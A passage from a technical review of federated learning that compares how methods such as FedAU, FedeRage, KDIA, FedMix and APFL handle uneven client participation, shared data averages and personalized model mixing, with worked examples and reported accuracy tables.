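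A stored update also goes out of date. Dora and Emil again have optima of 0 and 1 and equal curvatures of 1, and each takes one local step per round with step size 0.1. Emil last took part when the model was at 0.20, and his update was +0.08. He then misses 90 rounds while Dora takes part in all of them. Under MIFA, the server applies his +0.08 again in every round, although his update should shrink as the model approaches his optimum. The model passes the correct value of 0.50 and reaches 0.79 before he returns. FedVARP drifts towards the same point.

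Under cyclic participation, a client with a rate of 10% is away for 90 rounds at a time. These long absences may explain why MIFA, which reuses old updates, lost 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CINIC-10 when participation became cyclic, while FedAU lost less than 2 on each. FedAU doesn't use old updates, because every participant starts from the current model. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MIFA and FedVARP, since Wang and Ji tuned the step sizes for independent participation only.

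Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in the same setting in *Towards Performance-Enhanced Model-Contrastive Federated Learning using Historical Information in Heterogeneous Scenarios*. Changing from independent to cyclic participation lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.4% to 67.6% for MIFA, from 77.8% to 72.2% for FedVARP and only from 78.0% to 77.0% for FedAU. Their own method, PMFL, keeps FedAU's weights, blends earlier global models into the new one, and trains clients to keep their internal features close to the global model's. It beat FedAU by 0.4 to 1.0 points. They averaged the five best accuracies in each run, which favors methods whose accuracy fluctuates.

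Stored updates can also help when all clients are equally likely to take part, because they make the average vary less from round to round. Howlader and colleagues tested this case with five randomly chosen clients per round, 1–2% of the total in their image tests. On CIFAR-10 with one class per client, FedVARP was more accurate than the other existing methods, but it took slightly longer than FedAvg to reach 45% accuracy. FedAdaVR, which passes FedVARP's correction through an adaptive optimizer, reached 45% about 30% sooner than FedAvg. Most of these experiments used a single random seed.

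### How exact weights can fail

FedAU did better than dividing by the true participation rates, even though it only estimates those rates. Wang and Ji attribute this to the difference between a client's rate and how often it actually takes part. A client with a rate of 2% takes part in 200 of 10,000 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so it might take part in only 172. Dividing by the true rate would multiply each of its updates by 50, and the multipliers would add up to 8,600 instead of 10,000. A weight based on the client's actual participation would approach 58, which makes up the shortfall.

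If this explanation is right, the two methods should perform more alike under cyclic participation, where a client's record closely matches its rate. They did on three of the four datasets, but not on CIFAR-10. Step sizes may also have contributed to the difference between the methods, because Wang and Ji tuned each one separately. On both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, they chose a local step size of 0.1 for FedAU and 0.056 for the method using the true rates.

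The 2% minimum capped the correct weights at 50. When Wang and Ji removed it, a few clients participated extremely rarely, and the ranking of the methods changed completely. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing scores 10%.

| Method | Average rate 10% | Average rate 1% | Average rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAU, cutoff of 50 | 75.9% | 67.7% | 45.6% |
| Plain average of participants | 72.5% | 57.9% | 26.8% |
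| MIFA | 72.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| FedVARP | 59.5% | 10.0% | 12.8% |
| Division by the true rates | 14.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A client that takes part once in 10,000 rounds has a correct weight of 10,000. With 250 clients, its update moves the global model 40 times as far as training moved the client's local copy, which can undo all previous training. FedAU's cutoff limits the weight to 50, so the global model moves only a fifth as far as the local copy did. This weight is much too small to give the client its fair share of influence in the long run, but it keeps training stable.

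Large cutoffs remove this protection. With no minimum rate, cutoffs of 500 or more clearly reduced FedAU's accuracy, and with a cutoff of 100,000, longer than the whole run, the loss stopped being a valid number. A cutoff of 50 worked best for every minimum rate that Wang and Ji tried. In these tests, moderate but biased weights worked far better than unbiased weights that occasionally became enormous. Wang and Ji kept the step sizes from the earlier tests and acknowledge that much smaller steps might have slightly improved the methods that did little better than guessing, while slowing training.

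### Giving frequent clients more weight

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Accuracy in Federated Learning*, argue that a client that has trained in more rounds has more information to contribute, and that one with low training accuracy has more left to learn. Their method, FedFa, therefore raises the weight of both. (FedFreq, the companion rule to semi-supervised FedMix, does the reverse with frequent participants.)

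For the clients present in a round, let $a_i$ be client $i$'s share of the summed training accuracies and $f_i$ its share of the summed participation counts. FedFa gives the client two scores,

$$-\log_2 a_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log_2(1-f_i),$$

rescales each kind of score so that it adds up to one across the clients, and takes a weighted average of the two.

Suppose Dora has participated nine times and has a training accuracy of 90%, while Emil has participated once and has an accuracy of 30%. The frequency score gives Dora 96% of the weight, and the accuracy score gives Emil 83%. Averaging the two scores gives Dora 56% and Emil 44%, so the accuracy score offsets most of her advantage from participating more often. The accuracy score has less effect in larger groups. Among ten clients, halving a client's share of the total accuracy from 10% to 5% raises its accuracy score by only 30%,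 while doubling its share of total participation roughly doubles its frequency score.

Huang and colleagues tested FedFa with ten clients per round. On their most heterogeneous synthetic dataset, FedFa raised average accuracy from FedAvg's 55% to 77%, and accuracy for the worst-served fifth of clients from 1% to 37%. On handwritten letters, it raised the average from 71% to 78% and the worst fifth from 35% to 49%. On tweets, the two methods' averages were almost equal, and on synthetic data without skew, FedFa averaged 86% and FedAvg 89%.

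These results are weak evidence for the frequency score because FedFa also adds momentum on both the clients and the server, and used different step sizes from FedAvg in the main comparisons. When Huang and colleagues varied the balance between the two scores on the synthetic dataset, accuracy and frequency had roughly similar effects.

If participation rates differ permanently, FedFa's frequency score conflicts with FedAU. With Dora present in 90% of rounds and Emil in 10%, a plain average of those present settles around 0.06, although the correct value is 0.50. Weighting by the frequency score alone would lower it to about 0.015, because Emil would count for less in each round as well as appearing less often. The accuracy score may compensate, but only if the model is inaccurate on Emil's data.

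### Discounting old models

KDIA also favours frequent participants, but it applies its weights to stored models instead of new updates. *Tackling Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning through Knowledge Distillation with Inequitable Aggregation* (Ma, 2025) proposes it for systems in which only a small fraction of many clients train in each round. The server keeps a student model, which averages the models of the clients present, weighted by how much data each has, and a teacher model, which averages the latest stored model from every client. Each client starts local training from the student, then learns from its own labels and by imitating the teacher's predictions (knowledge distillation). The client also trains on artificial features from a generator on the server, which produces all classes about equally often.

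A client's weight in the teacher is proportional to

$$\sqrt[3]{e^{-(t-t_k)}\,m_k\,n_k},$$

where $t-t_k$ is the number of rounds since client $k$ last took part, $m_k$ counts how often it has taken part and $n_k$ is its number of examples. This is the geometric mean of the three factors that Ma calls frequencies. A client that has never taken part has a weight of zero, which makes sense because its stored model contains nothing learned from its data.

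The first factor falls quickly. Other things being equal, a client that last took part three rounds ago has 37% of the weight of one taking part now, and after ten rounds it has 4%. If the server picks 10% of clients at random in each round, clients that took part in the latest five rounds account for about 89% of the teacher's weight, so the teacher works much like an average over recent rounds, even though it formally includes every client.

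Ma tested KDIA with 100 clients, ten per round. When client data was heavily skewed (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1), the teacher model reached 57.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.4% for FedAvg and 54.1% for the best of the other six methods. It reached 24.9% on CIFAR-100, against FedAvg's 22.2%, and 46.1% on CINIC-10, against 42.4%. With little skew (a parameter of 5), the gain over FedAvg on CIFAR-10 was only 2 points, and another method, MOON, was slightly more accurate than KDIA on CINIC-10.

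Most of the gain came from using a teacher, whichever rule it used to weight clients. In a test without the generator, a teacher that weighted clients only by their amount of data reached 55.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Participation counts alone gave 56.5%, recency alone 55.5% and the geometric mean of all three 57.1%. These differences are about as large as the variation between random seeds. The server picked clients at random, so their participation counts gradually evened out and could not matter much by the end of training.

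A server could therefore use KDIA and FedAU together. Suppose a rural clinic returns after 50 rounds. While it was away, KDIA's teacher gave its old model almost no weight, which is sensible because the model was stale. FedAU would give the clinic's new update a large weight to correct for unequal representation. But KDIA alone doesn't correct a lasting difference in participation. Its student is biased towards frequent clients, as any plain average is, and its teacher gives them extra weight because they have higher participation counts and are more likely to have taken part recently.

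### Raising the weight of high losses

Earlier work by Rahimi and Kalogerias showed that plain averaging minimizes an objective weighted by participation. Their method in *FEDERAGE* (2026) keeps the plain average but changes what clients minimize, so that data with high losses count more. If the model performs poorly for clients that rarely participate, their losses will be high and their influence will grow. The method doesn't need a record or estimate of how often they participate.

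The objective combines the average loss, with weight $1-\gamma$, and the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of losses, with weight $\gamma$. The second part is called the conditional value-at-risk. Each client stores a threshold that separates high losses from the rest. At every local step, it multiplies the gradient by

$$w = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma+\gamma/\alpha & \text{if the batch's loss reaches the threshold,}\\ 1-\gamma & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

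With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, high-loss batches get a weight $w$ of 5.5 and other batches get 0.5. The client also adjusts the threshold in proportion to $w-1$, raising it by 4.5 units after a high-loss batch and lowering it by 0.5 after any other, so it settles where a tenth of batches exceed it. Clients send the threshold, a single number, along with their models, and the server averages both.

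FedeRage can work very well when clients participate unequally. Suppose the server picks Dora in 90% of rounds and Emil in the other 10%, so that FedAvg settles around 0.10. Emil's loss is higher than Dora's until the model reaches 0.50, which is exactly where FedeRage's objective has its minimum with these settings.

But a client's loss can also be high because its labels are wrong. If label errors add 0.5 to Dora's loss whatever the model's parameters are, her loss is always higher than Emil's. The minimum then moves to 0.05, even further from Emil's optimum than FedAvg's answer. FedeRage cannot distinguish neglected data from noisy data, whereas FedAU's weights don't depend on the loss.

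Rahimi and Kalogerias tested FedeRage with 30 clients that each held data from at most two classes. Three clients took part in each of the 10,000 rounds. In the uneven setting, the three clients with the rarest classes seldom took part. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs.

| Method | MNIST, even | MNIST, uneven | Fashion-MNIST, even | Fashion-MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven |
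|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 79.5% | 78.2% | 75.1% | 61.8% | 51.4% | 50.6% |
| FedProx | 79.2% | 77.9% | 75.1% | 61.8% | 52.2% | 50.3% |
| SCAFFOLD | 97.0% | 95.0% | 84.2% | 77.4% | 51.2% | 50.6% |
| FedeRage | 96.0% | 95.9% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 57.4% | 56.3% |

FedeRage had the highest accuracy in all three tests with uneven participation, while SCAFFOLD was slightly ahead in two of the tests with even participation. The clearest evidence that FedeRage helps with uneven participation comes from Fashion-MNIST, where it lowered FedAvg's accuracy by 13 points and FedeRage's by almost nothing. On that dataset, FedeRage also remained accurate for the three clients that rarely participated, while SCAFFOLD was much less accurate for them than for the others.

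On MNIST and CIFAR-10, FedeRage's advantage over FedAvg was nearly as large with equal participation as with unequal participation, so most of its gain on those datasets must come from something other than handling unequal participation. It may come from reducing the swings between rounds. Three clients with two classes each can cover at most six of the ten classes, and FedAvg's accuracy on MNIST had a standard deviation of about 9 points even with equal participation.

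SCAFFOLD did well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it failed in NIID-Bench when the server sampled 10 of 100 clients. In Rahimi and Kalogerias's procedure, all clients receive the new model and train in every round, and the only step that can fail is sending their models back. This may have kept SCAFFOLD's control variates more up to date than they would be on phones that are switched off. None of the three competing methods corrects for participation, so the comparison can't show whether FedeRage is better or worse than FedAU.

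### How the test settings affect the gains

Participation weights help most when participation is very uneven and related to the data. Wang and Ji changed how uneven participation was on CIFAR-10 by varying its Dirichlet parameter. At 0.01, the most uneven setting, FedAU's accuracy was 4.6 points higher than the plain average's (76.9% against 72.3%). At 1.0, the gap was only 1.2 points (78.0% against 76.8%).

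In the FedAU and FedeRage simulations, a client's participation depended on the classes in its data. This is a reasonable way to reproduce the problem, but it also favours methods that correct for participation. If participation were unrelated to the data, large weights for clients that rarely participate would mainly add noise. KDIA's gains came from tests in which the server picked clients uniformly at random, so they are not evidence that participation weights correct a lasting bias.

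The methods' inventors also chose the minimum participation rate in their simulations, and this choice can change which method scores best. Dividing each client's update by its true participation rate scored 77.0% on CIFAR-10 with Wang and Ji's minimum of 2%, almost as much as FedAU, but 14.9% without the minimum.

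## What simulations show about sharing averaged data

Participation weights change how much each client counts, but every client still trains only on its own data. Clients can also learn something about each other's data, as they did when Zhao and colleagues gave them a shared set of images. In averaged-data FedMix, which Yoon and colleagues proposed in 2021, clients exchange averages of their examples instead of the examples themselves. The method changes the loss that clients minimize during local training, but not the server's aggregation weights. In the hardest test Yoon and colleagues ran, it closed about half of the gap between FedAvg and training with other clients' raw data. The gain was much smaller under milder skew, and a rival group found almost no gain.

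### Mixup and the forbidden ideal

FedMix builds on Mixup, a method for ordinary central training that Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced. Mixup trains a network on blends of two examples,

$$\tilde x = (1-\lambda)x_i + \lambda x_j, \qquad \tilde y = (1-\lambda)y_i + \lambda y_j,$$

where $x$ is an image and $y$ is its label, written as a list of class shares. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat, 0.3 dog. Mixup draws the mixing weight $\lambda$ at random for each training step.

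Blending lowered one network's error from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues argue that blending tends to make the network's predictions change gradually between examples. They did not get these gains when they blended only examples of the same class. This is a problem for a federated client that holds only images of cats and trucks, because it cannot blend a cat with a deer.

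Such a client would ideally blend its own examples with raw examples from all the other clients, which Yoon and colleagues call global Mixup. Sharing raw examples would defeat the purpose of federated learning, so they use global Mixup only as a benchmark.

### How FedMix replaces examples with averages

In FedMix, each client divides its examples into groups, then averages the images in each group pixel by pixel and averages their labels. The server collects these averages and sends them to the clients that train. Clients send their averages to the server only once unless their data change. In most of the experiments, each client's whole dataset formed one group, so 60 clients on CIFAR-10 exchanged 60 blurred images, each an average of about 833 photographs.

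The simplest way to use an average is to treat it as an ordinary example and blend it with a local one. This is NaiveMix. FedMix instead starts from the loss of the forbidden blend. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the loss on input $x$ with label $y$. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is linear in the label, so the loss of the blend splits into

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(\tilde x,y_i)+\lambda\,\ell(\tilde x,y_j).$$

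If $\lambda$ is small, $\tilde x$ lies close to $a=(1-\lambda)x_i$, the local image slightly dimmed. A straight-line approximation around that point gives

$$\ell(\tilde x,y)\approx \ell(a,y)+\lambda\,\nabla_x\ell(a,y)\cdot x_j,$$

where $\nabla_x\ell$ is the gradient with respect to the input instead of the model's parameters. Inserting this into both parts and dropping everything multiplied by $\lambda^2$ leaves

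$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(a,y_i)+\lambda\,\ell(a,y_j)+\lambda\,\nabla_x\ell(a,y_i)\cdot x_j.$$

This expression is linear in the other client's image and label, so its average over many examples equals its value at their average. The client can therefore replace $x_j$ and $y_j$ with $\bar x_j$ and $\bar y_j$, which gives the FedMix loss.

A model with one feature shows how good the approximation is. Suppose it gives class 1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Dora has an example of class 1 with $x=2$. Emil has two examples of class 0, with values of −1 and −5, so he shares only their average, −3. Dora's loss is then:

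| Loss | Mixing weight 0.05 | Mixing weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Blending with Emil's two raw examples (average) | 0.248 | 0.838 |
| FedMix | 0.254 | 1.217 |
| NaiveMix | 0.248 | 0.724 |

FedMix is 2% too high at a mixing weight of 0.05 and 45% too high at 0.5.

NaiveMix is even closer to the ideal at 0.05. Expanding its loss in the same way gives the FedMix formula, apart from terms in $\lambda^2$. The derivation therefore justifies both methods equally and can't explain any advantage of FedMix over NaiveMix.

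FedMix also takes more computation per round, because the client has to differentiate a loss that already contains a gradient. Yoon and colleagues report that it reached 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about the same time as FedAvg, 1.94 hours against 1.95. But FedMix took 162 rounds and FedAvg took 283, so each FedMix round must have taken about 1.7 times as long. FedMix also used about twice as much memory.

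### The inventors' results

Yoon and colleagues tested FedMix on four datasets. Each client held two classes in the CIFAR-10 test and 20 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 test. In FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, each client held one writer's samples. In the Shakespeare test, each client held the lines of one speaking role, and the model predicted the next character of text. Letters cannot be averaged like pixels, so in that test the clients blended the lists of numbers that the network uses to represent letters.

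| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | FEMNIST | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 73.8% | 50.4% | 85.3% | 54.7% |
| Mixup within each client | 73.0% | 54.8% | 82.8% | 53.7% |
| NaiveMix | 77.4% | 53.8% | 85.9% | 56.9% |
| FedMix | 81.2% | 56.7% | 86.5% | 56.9% |
| Mixup with others' raw data | 88.2% | 61.4% | 88.2% | 54.4% |

FedMix gained 7.4 points over FedAvg on CIFAR-10 but only 1.2 on FEMNIST, where the differences between clients are those between real writers. Oddly, on Shakespeare, blending with raw data did not help, yet both approximations of it gained 2.2 points.

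The CIFAR-10 gain depends heavily on how skewed the clients are:

| Split of CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | FedMix | Mixup with others' raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes per client | 73.8% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
| Three classes per client | 84.2% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Five classes per client | 86.8% | 87.9% | 90.9% |
| Dirichlet, 0.2 | 83.9% | 86.4% | 91.1% |
| Dirichlet, 0.5 | 87.6% | 88.4% | 91.1% |
| Even | 89.3% | 89.1% | 91.4% |

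Giving each client one more class reduces the gain from 7.4 points to 0.9, and the gain disappears when all clients have the same data distribution. Raw-data mixing still beats FedAvg by 2 points in that case, presumably because Mixup helps even without skew.

FedMix helped most when few clients trained in each round. When each client held data from two classes, FedMix raised accuracy from 63.3% to 74.7% with 10% of clients (six) training per round, and from 83.1% to 84.3% with all of them training. Six such clients often leave several classes out of a round, and the averaged data may keep the model from forgetting those classes.

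Sharing averaged data might also help clients that rarely connect, since an average they have sent once stays in use while they are away. But the server picked clients uniformly at random, so the test didn't measure the effect when some clients consistently participate less than others. With a mixing weight of 0.05, an absent client's average would also have little influence.

Adding the FedProx penalty made FedMix worse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 78.9%, better than FedProx alone (77.3%) but below FedMix alone. The penalty restrains local models, which may also limit what they can learn from the averages.

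Simply training longer on each client closes much of the gap between FedAvg and FedMix. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, clients went through their data twice per round. With five passes, FedAvg reached 80.7% and FedMix 83.0%. The extra passes improved FedAvg nearly as much as sharing averages had, without any exchange of data.

### How much of the gain comes from other clients?

Several of the inventors' own tests suggest that FedMix does something other than imitate raw-data mixing. In one of them, they kept the mixing weight fixed for both methods on CIFAR-10 instead of drawing it at random for raw-data mixing:

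| Mixing weight | FedMix | Mixup with others' raw data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| 0.1 | 80.5% | 80.4% |
| 0.2 | 77.7% | 81.1% |
| 0.5 | 67.1% | 63.6% |

As the theory predicts, FedMix gets worse and the ideal method it approximates gets better when the weight on other clients' data rises from 0.05 to 0.2. At 0.05, however, FedMix beats the ideal method by 1.8 points. At 0.5, both do worse than FedAvg, probably because the client's own data then count for too little.

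Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the averages with random noise. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.9%, slightly higher than NaiveMix achieved with real averages. So more than half of FedMix's gain over FedAvg on this dataset doesn't require any information about other clients. On CIFAR-100, noise added less than a point to FedAvg's accuracy, but ordinary Mixup within each client added 4.4 of the 6.3 points that FedMix gained. Other clients' averages probably contribute something, since FedMix beat every such control on all three image datasets, but the contribution looks closer to two or three points than to seven.

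FedMix's lead over NaiveMix is also uncertain. NaiveMix scored 77.4% in the main CIFAR-10 comparison, with a mixing weight of 0.1. In an appendix, it scored 79.9% at the same weight and 80.6% at 0.2, which is 0.6 points behind FedMix. The tables don't report the variation between runs, so we can't tell whether that difference is real.

### What an average reveals

Sharing averaged data does not guarantee privacy. The average of 833 photographs is a blur of colour, but a client with only one example would send the example itself. The survey *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) argues that averages from clients with little data still contain much of the raw information.

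Sharing average labels reveals some information however large the group being averaged. The average label over a client's whole dataset gives the exact share of each class. If the classes are diagnoses, a clinic that shared this average would reveal to the other clients what share of its patients has each disease.

Sending averages repeatedly can reveal more than sending one. Suppose a client sends the average of its 100 images, adds one photograph, and sends a new average. Anyone who has both averages can multiply the new one by 101, subtract 100 times the old one, and recover the added photograph exactly. Yoon and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest updating the averages only after enough data have changed on enough clients.

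They propose other safeguards too, and most cost little accuracy:

- Larger groups: on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed between 79.5% and 81.4% whether a client averaged five images at a time or its whole dataset.
- A minimum dataset size: on FEMNIST, excluding the averages of clients with fewer than 100 examples gave the best accuracy of the thresholds tested.
- Further averaging by the server: combining the averages of four clients gave 81.6%, and of ten clients 78.4%. This hides clients from one another, but not from the server.
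- Random noise on the averages.

Adding noise can provide a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which requires that replacing any one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. Yoon and colleagues left it to future work to connect their noise to this guarantee, but a rough calculation is possible.

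A standard formula sets the standard deviation of the noise to

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Delta$ is the furthest that replacing one image can move the average. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If they lie between 0 and 1, then $\Delta$ is $\sqrt{3072}/M$, or about $55/M$, for an average of $M$ images. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, an average of 833 images needs noise of 0.32 in every number, while an average of five needs noise of 54.

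The inventors tested noise of up to 0.3, but only on averages of 5, 10 and 20 images, where it falls far short of this guarantee. Accuracy ranged from 78.7% to 81.7%, and at the highest noise level it was at least 81% for all three group sizes. Adding that much noise to averages of whole datasets might therefore do little harm to accuracy, and it would nearly meet the guarantee for the images, though not for the labels. But it would also hide most of the detail left in images so blurred by averaging, and clients would be training with little more than random noise, as in the control test.

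### Tests by other researchers

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Matching Data Synthesis for Non-IID Federated Learning*, compared FedMix with their own method, HFMDS-FL, using 20 clients. Accuracies are averages over three runs:

| Split | FedAvg | FedMix | HFMDS-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes per client | 50.4% | 51.3% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.05 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 46.7% |
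| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.01 | 28.5% | 26.3% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ten classes per client | 28.2% | 28.2% | 29.9% |

FedMix could not be distinguished from FedAvg, because FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.6 to 6.7 points. Li, Sun and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear improvement to mismatched labels. For example, a blend of a 6 and a 9 looks like an 8 but is labeled half 6 and half 9. Mixup researchers call this problem manifold intrusion. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that learn safer mixing weights or avoid blending examples that are far apart. Mismatched labels are at most part of the explanation, because ordinary Mixup produces the same mismatches and still improves central training.

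The settings probably matter as much. The network was smaller, and clients went through their data once per round instead of twice. In addition, the inventors of a competing method ran this comparison.

Li, Sun and colleagues also measured how closely the shared images resemble real ones. On the two-class split, FedMix's averages differed from the originals by roughly 9% of the brightness range, and HFMDS-FL's synthetic images by roughly 15%. But their version of FedMix averaged only two images at a time, which is nearly the least private choice. The result is a good reason to avoid such small groups, but it is little evidence about averages of hundreds of images.

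Yan, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Data Augmentation for Feature Distribution Skewed Federated Learning*, tested feature skew instead, adding FedMix to eight training methods. On Office-Caltech-10, a set of object photographs from four sources, FedMix raised average accuracy for seven of the eight, though by only 1.1 points for FedAvg. On DomainNet, whose six clients hold drawings, paintings, photographs and other styles, FedMix lowered accuracy for four of the eight, in one case by 5.5 points. The benefit also depended on the network. With a ResNet-18 on Office-Caltech-10, FedMix raised FedAvg's accuracy from 43.7% to 53.8%.

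Yan and colleagues found that, with larger images and groups of five, sharing the averages added 156 MB of communication on Office-Caltech-10 and 567 MB on DomainNet, more than the size of the model. Yoon and colleagues had considered the extra communication negligible, which is true for one small image per client.

In FedRDN, each client shares six numbers, the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel. During training, a client standardizes each of its images with the numbers of a randomly chosen client, so its model trains on its own images under other clients' lighting and contrast. In the paper that proposed it, FedRDN raised FedAvg's accuracy on Office-Caltech-10 from 62.5% to 69.8%, while FedMix reached 63.6%. It also improved all eight methods on both datasets. FedRDN can't supply missing classes, so it can't replace FedMix under label skew.

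By 2026, researchers in this area had largely stopped using FedMix as a baseline. In *FedXDS*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) compared their data-sharing method with eleven others in their main tests, but not with FedMix. *WHERE to Generate Matters* (2026) cites FedMix as an approximation of Mixup across clients. It criticizes data-augmentation methods in general for not deciding how many new examples each client needs in each class. Its own method, FedEAS, sets those numbers from each client's label skew.

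### What later methods share instead

Some later methods still mix images, but only within each client. *Balancing Label Imbalance in Federated Environments Using Only Mixup and Artificially-Labeled Noise* (2024) adds differentially private mixed images to clients' own training data. Others share synthetic images. HFMDS-FL makes them by adjusting random noise until the network responds to it much as it would to a real image of the class, so the synthetic images need not look like any photograph.

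FedXDS shares parts of real images. After some rounds of FedAvg, each client uses the model to find the pixels that matter most for classifying an image. It sets the rest (70% of the pixels in the main tests) to zero, adds noise, and sends the result to the server with the image's label. Every client then trains on its own data and on the pooled fragments.

On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, FedXDS reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for FedAvg and 78.9% for FedFed, another method that shares processed data. It took 23 rounds to reach 60%, compared with 79 rounds for FedAvg. As with FedMix, too much shared data reduced accuracy. With ten clients, giving the fragments the same weight as a client's own data lowered accuracy to 61.2%, below FedAvg's 72.9%.

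These gains are larger than FedMix's, but the privacy guarantee is weak. FedXDS uses metric privacy, in which the permitted factor is $e^{\varepsilon d}$ and so grows with the distance $d$ between two images. The main tests set $\varepsilon$ to 20. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel from minimum to maximum gives a distance of 1 and a permitted factor of about 485 million. The proof also applies the same mask to both images, but the method computes a separate mask for each, so two nearly identical images with different masks could produce outputs further apart than the proof allows.

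The attack tests are therefore more informative than the guarantee. Hoefler and colleagues tried to infer whether an image had been in the training data and also trained a network to reconstruct the original images from the fragments. Both attacks worked less well on masked images than on whole images with the same privacy setting.

A month later, the same researchers published a method closer to FedMix, with a stronger guarantee. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) describes this method, FedKT-CSD, in which clients average compact codes instead of pixels. Each client passes its images through a publicly available encoder, a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers $z$. For every class, it sends the number of images, the sum of their codes, and the sum of the products $zz^\top$, which records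 how the codes vary. Through secure aggregation, the server receives only the totals over all clients, and it adds noise to them. From these noisy totals, it computes a mean and spread for each class, draws new codes from the corresponding bell curve, and decodes them into synthetic images on which it trains a model.

Totals don't depend on which client contributed what, so the synthetic images come from the same distribution whether clients hold one class each or an even mix. Label skew therefore cannot hurt the result, and a single round of communication is enough. Averaging also does less damage here than in FedMix, because the average of a class's codes can still decode to a recognizable image, and the spread preserves variety that a plain average loses. Hoefler and colleagues report accuracy competitive with methods with no formal privacy, and sometimes better.

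FedKT-CSD guarantees true differential privacy for the content of each image, but its basic version treats class labels as public, so the clinic's diagnoses would need extra protection. The server computes the exact totals before adding noise, so clients must trust it to add the noise. The method also needs a public encoder that suits the clients' images, which may be harder to find for unusual medical scans than for everyday photographs.

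## What simulations show about mixing models and optimizer state

Clients that share summaries of their data still all get the same model. A client can instead keep its own model and mix it with the shared one, or mix part of the optimizer state used to train it. Both methods show large gains in simulations, but some of those gains come from an easier test or a better local optimizer rather than the mixing.

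### A penalty for leaving the average

Hanzely and Richtárik (2020), in *Federated Learning of a Mixture of Global and Local Models*, give each of $n$ clients its own model $x_i$ and minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert^2,$$

where $f_i$ is client $i$'s loss and $\bar x$ is the average of the clients' models. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty for straying from that average. At zero, every client trains alone. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, all clients end up with the same model.

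At the minimum, each model equals the average minus a multiple of its own gradient:

$$x_i=\bar x-\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla f_i(x_i).$$

Suppose Dora and Emil have optima of 0 and 1 and equal curvatures of 1. The average is 0.50, so with $\lambda=1$ Dora's model must satisfy $x=0.50-x$, which gives 0.25, and Emil's model is 0.75. With $\lambda=9$, the models are 0.45 and 0.55.

Hanzely and Richtárik prove that the clients' average loss never exceeds that of the best shared model, and never rises when the penalty gets weaker. In the example, it is 0.125 for the shared model, 0.031 with $\lambda=1$ and zero with no penalty. So on the training data, a client always does best alone. Sharing is useful because a client with few examples can't locate its own optimum reliably. Suppose the optima estimated from Dora's and Emil's data have independent errors of variance 0.5. The expected squared distance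 from a client's true optimum is then 0.5 if it trains alone. It is also 0.5 for the plain average, which is less noisy but biased. With $\lambda=1$, it is 0.375. If both clients had the same true optimum, the plain average would be best.

Their objective also suggests another interpretation of FedAvg. If Emil's curvature is 4 and Dora's is 1, solving the penalized problem with $\lambda=1$ gives 0.31 for Dora and 0.92 for Emil. Their average is 0.62, close to the 0.60 at which FedAvg settled with ten local steps and well below the correct shared value of 0.80. Hanzely and Richtárik argue that local steps steer training towards a mixture of shared and local models, so they should not be seen as a flawed way to find the best shared model.

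One proposed algorithm tosses a biased coin at every iteration to decide whether all clients take a local step or the server moves every model part of the way towards the average. The best probability of an averaging step is $\lambda/(\lambda+L)$, where $L$ is the upper limit on curvature, and each averaging step should then move the models halfway to the average. The number of communication rounds is also proportional to $\lambda/(\lambda+L)$, so with $\lambda=L/9$, clients need to communicate only a tenth as often as they would to find a single shared model. This basic version only gets close to the solution, but a second version removes the remaining error by storing past gradients. The experiments measured how fast the algorithms converge on simple classifiers. They didn't measure accuracy on new data, so they can't show when a mixture predicts better than purely local models or a single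 shared model.

### Learning how much to mix

Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2020), in *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning*, do measure accuracy on new data. In their method, APFL, a client uses the blend

$$\bar v_i=\alpha_i v_i+(1-\alpha_i)w,$$

where $w$ is the global model, $v_i$ is a local model and $\alpha_i$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. The client trains its copy of $w$ as in FedAvg and sends only that copy to the server. It also trains $v_i$, which never leaves the device, to make the blend as good as possible.

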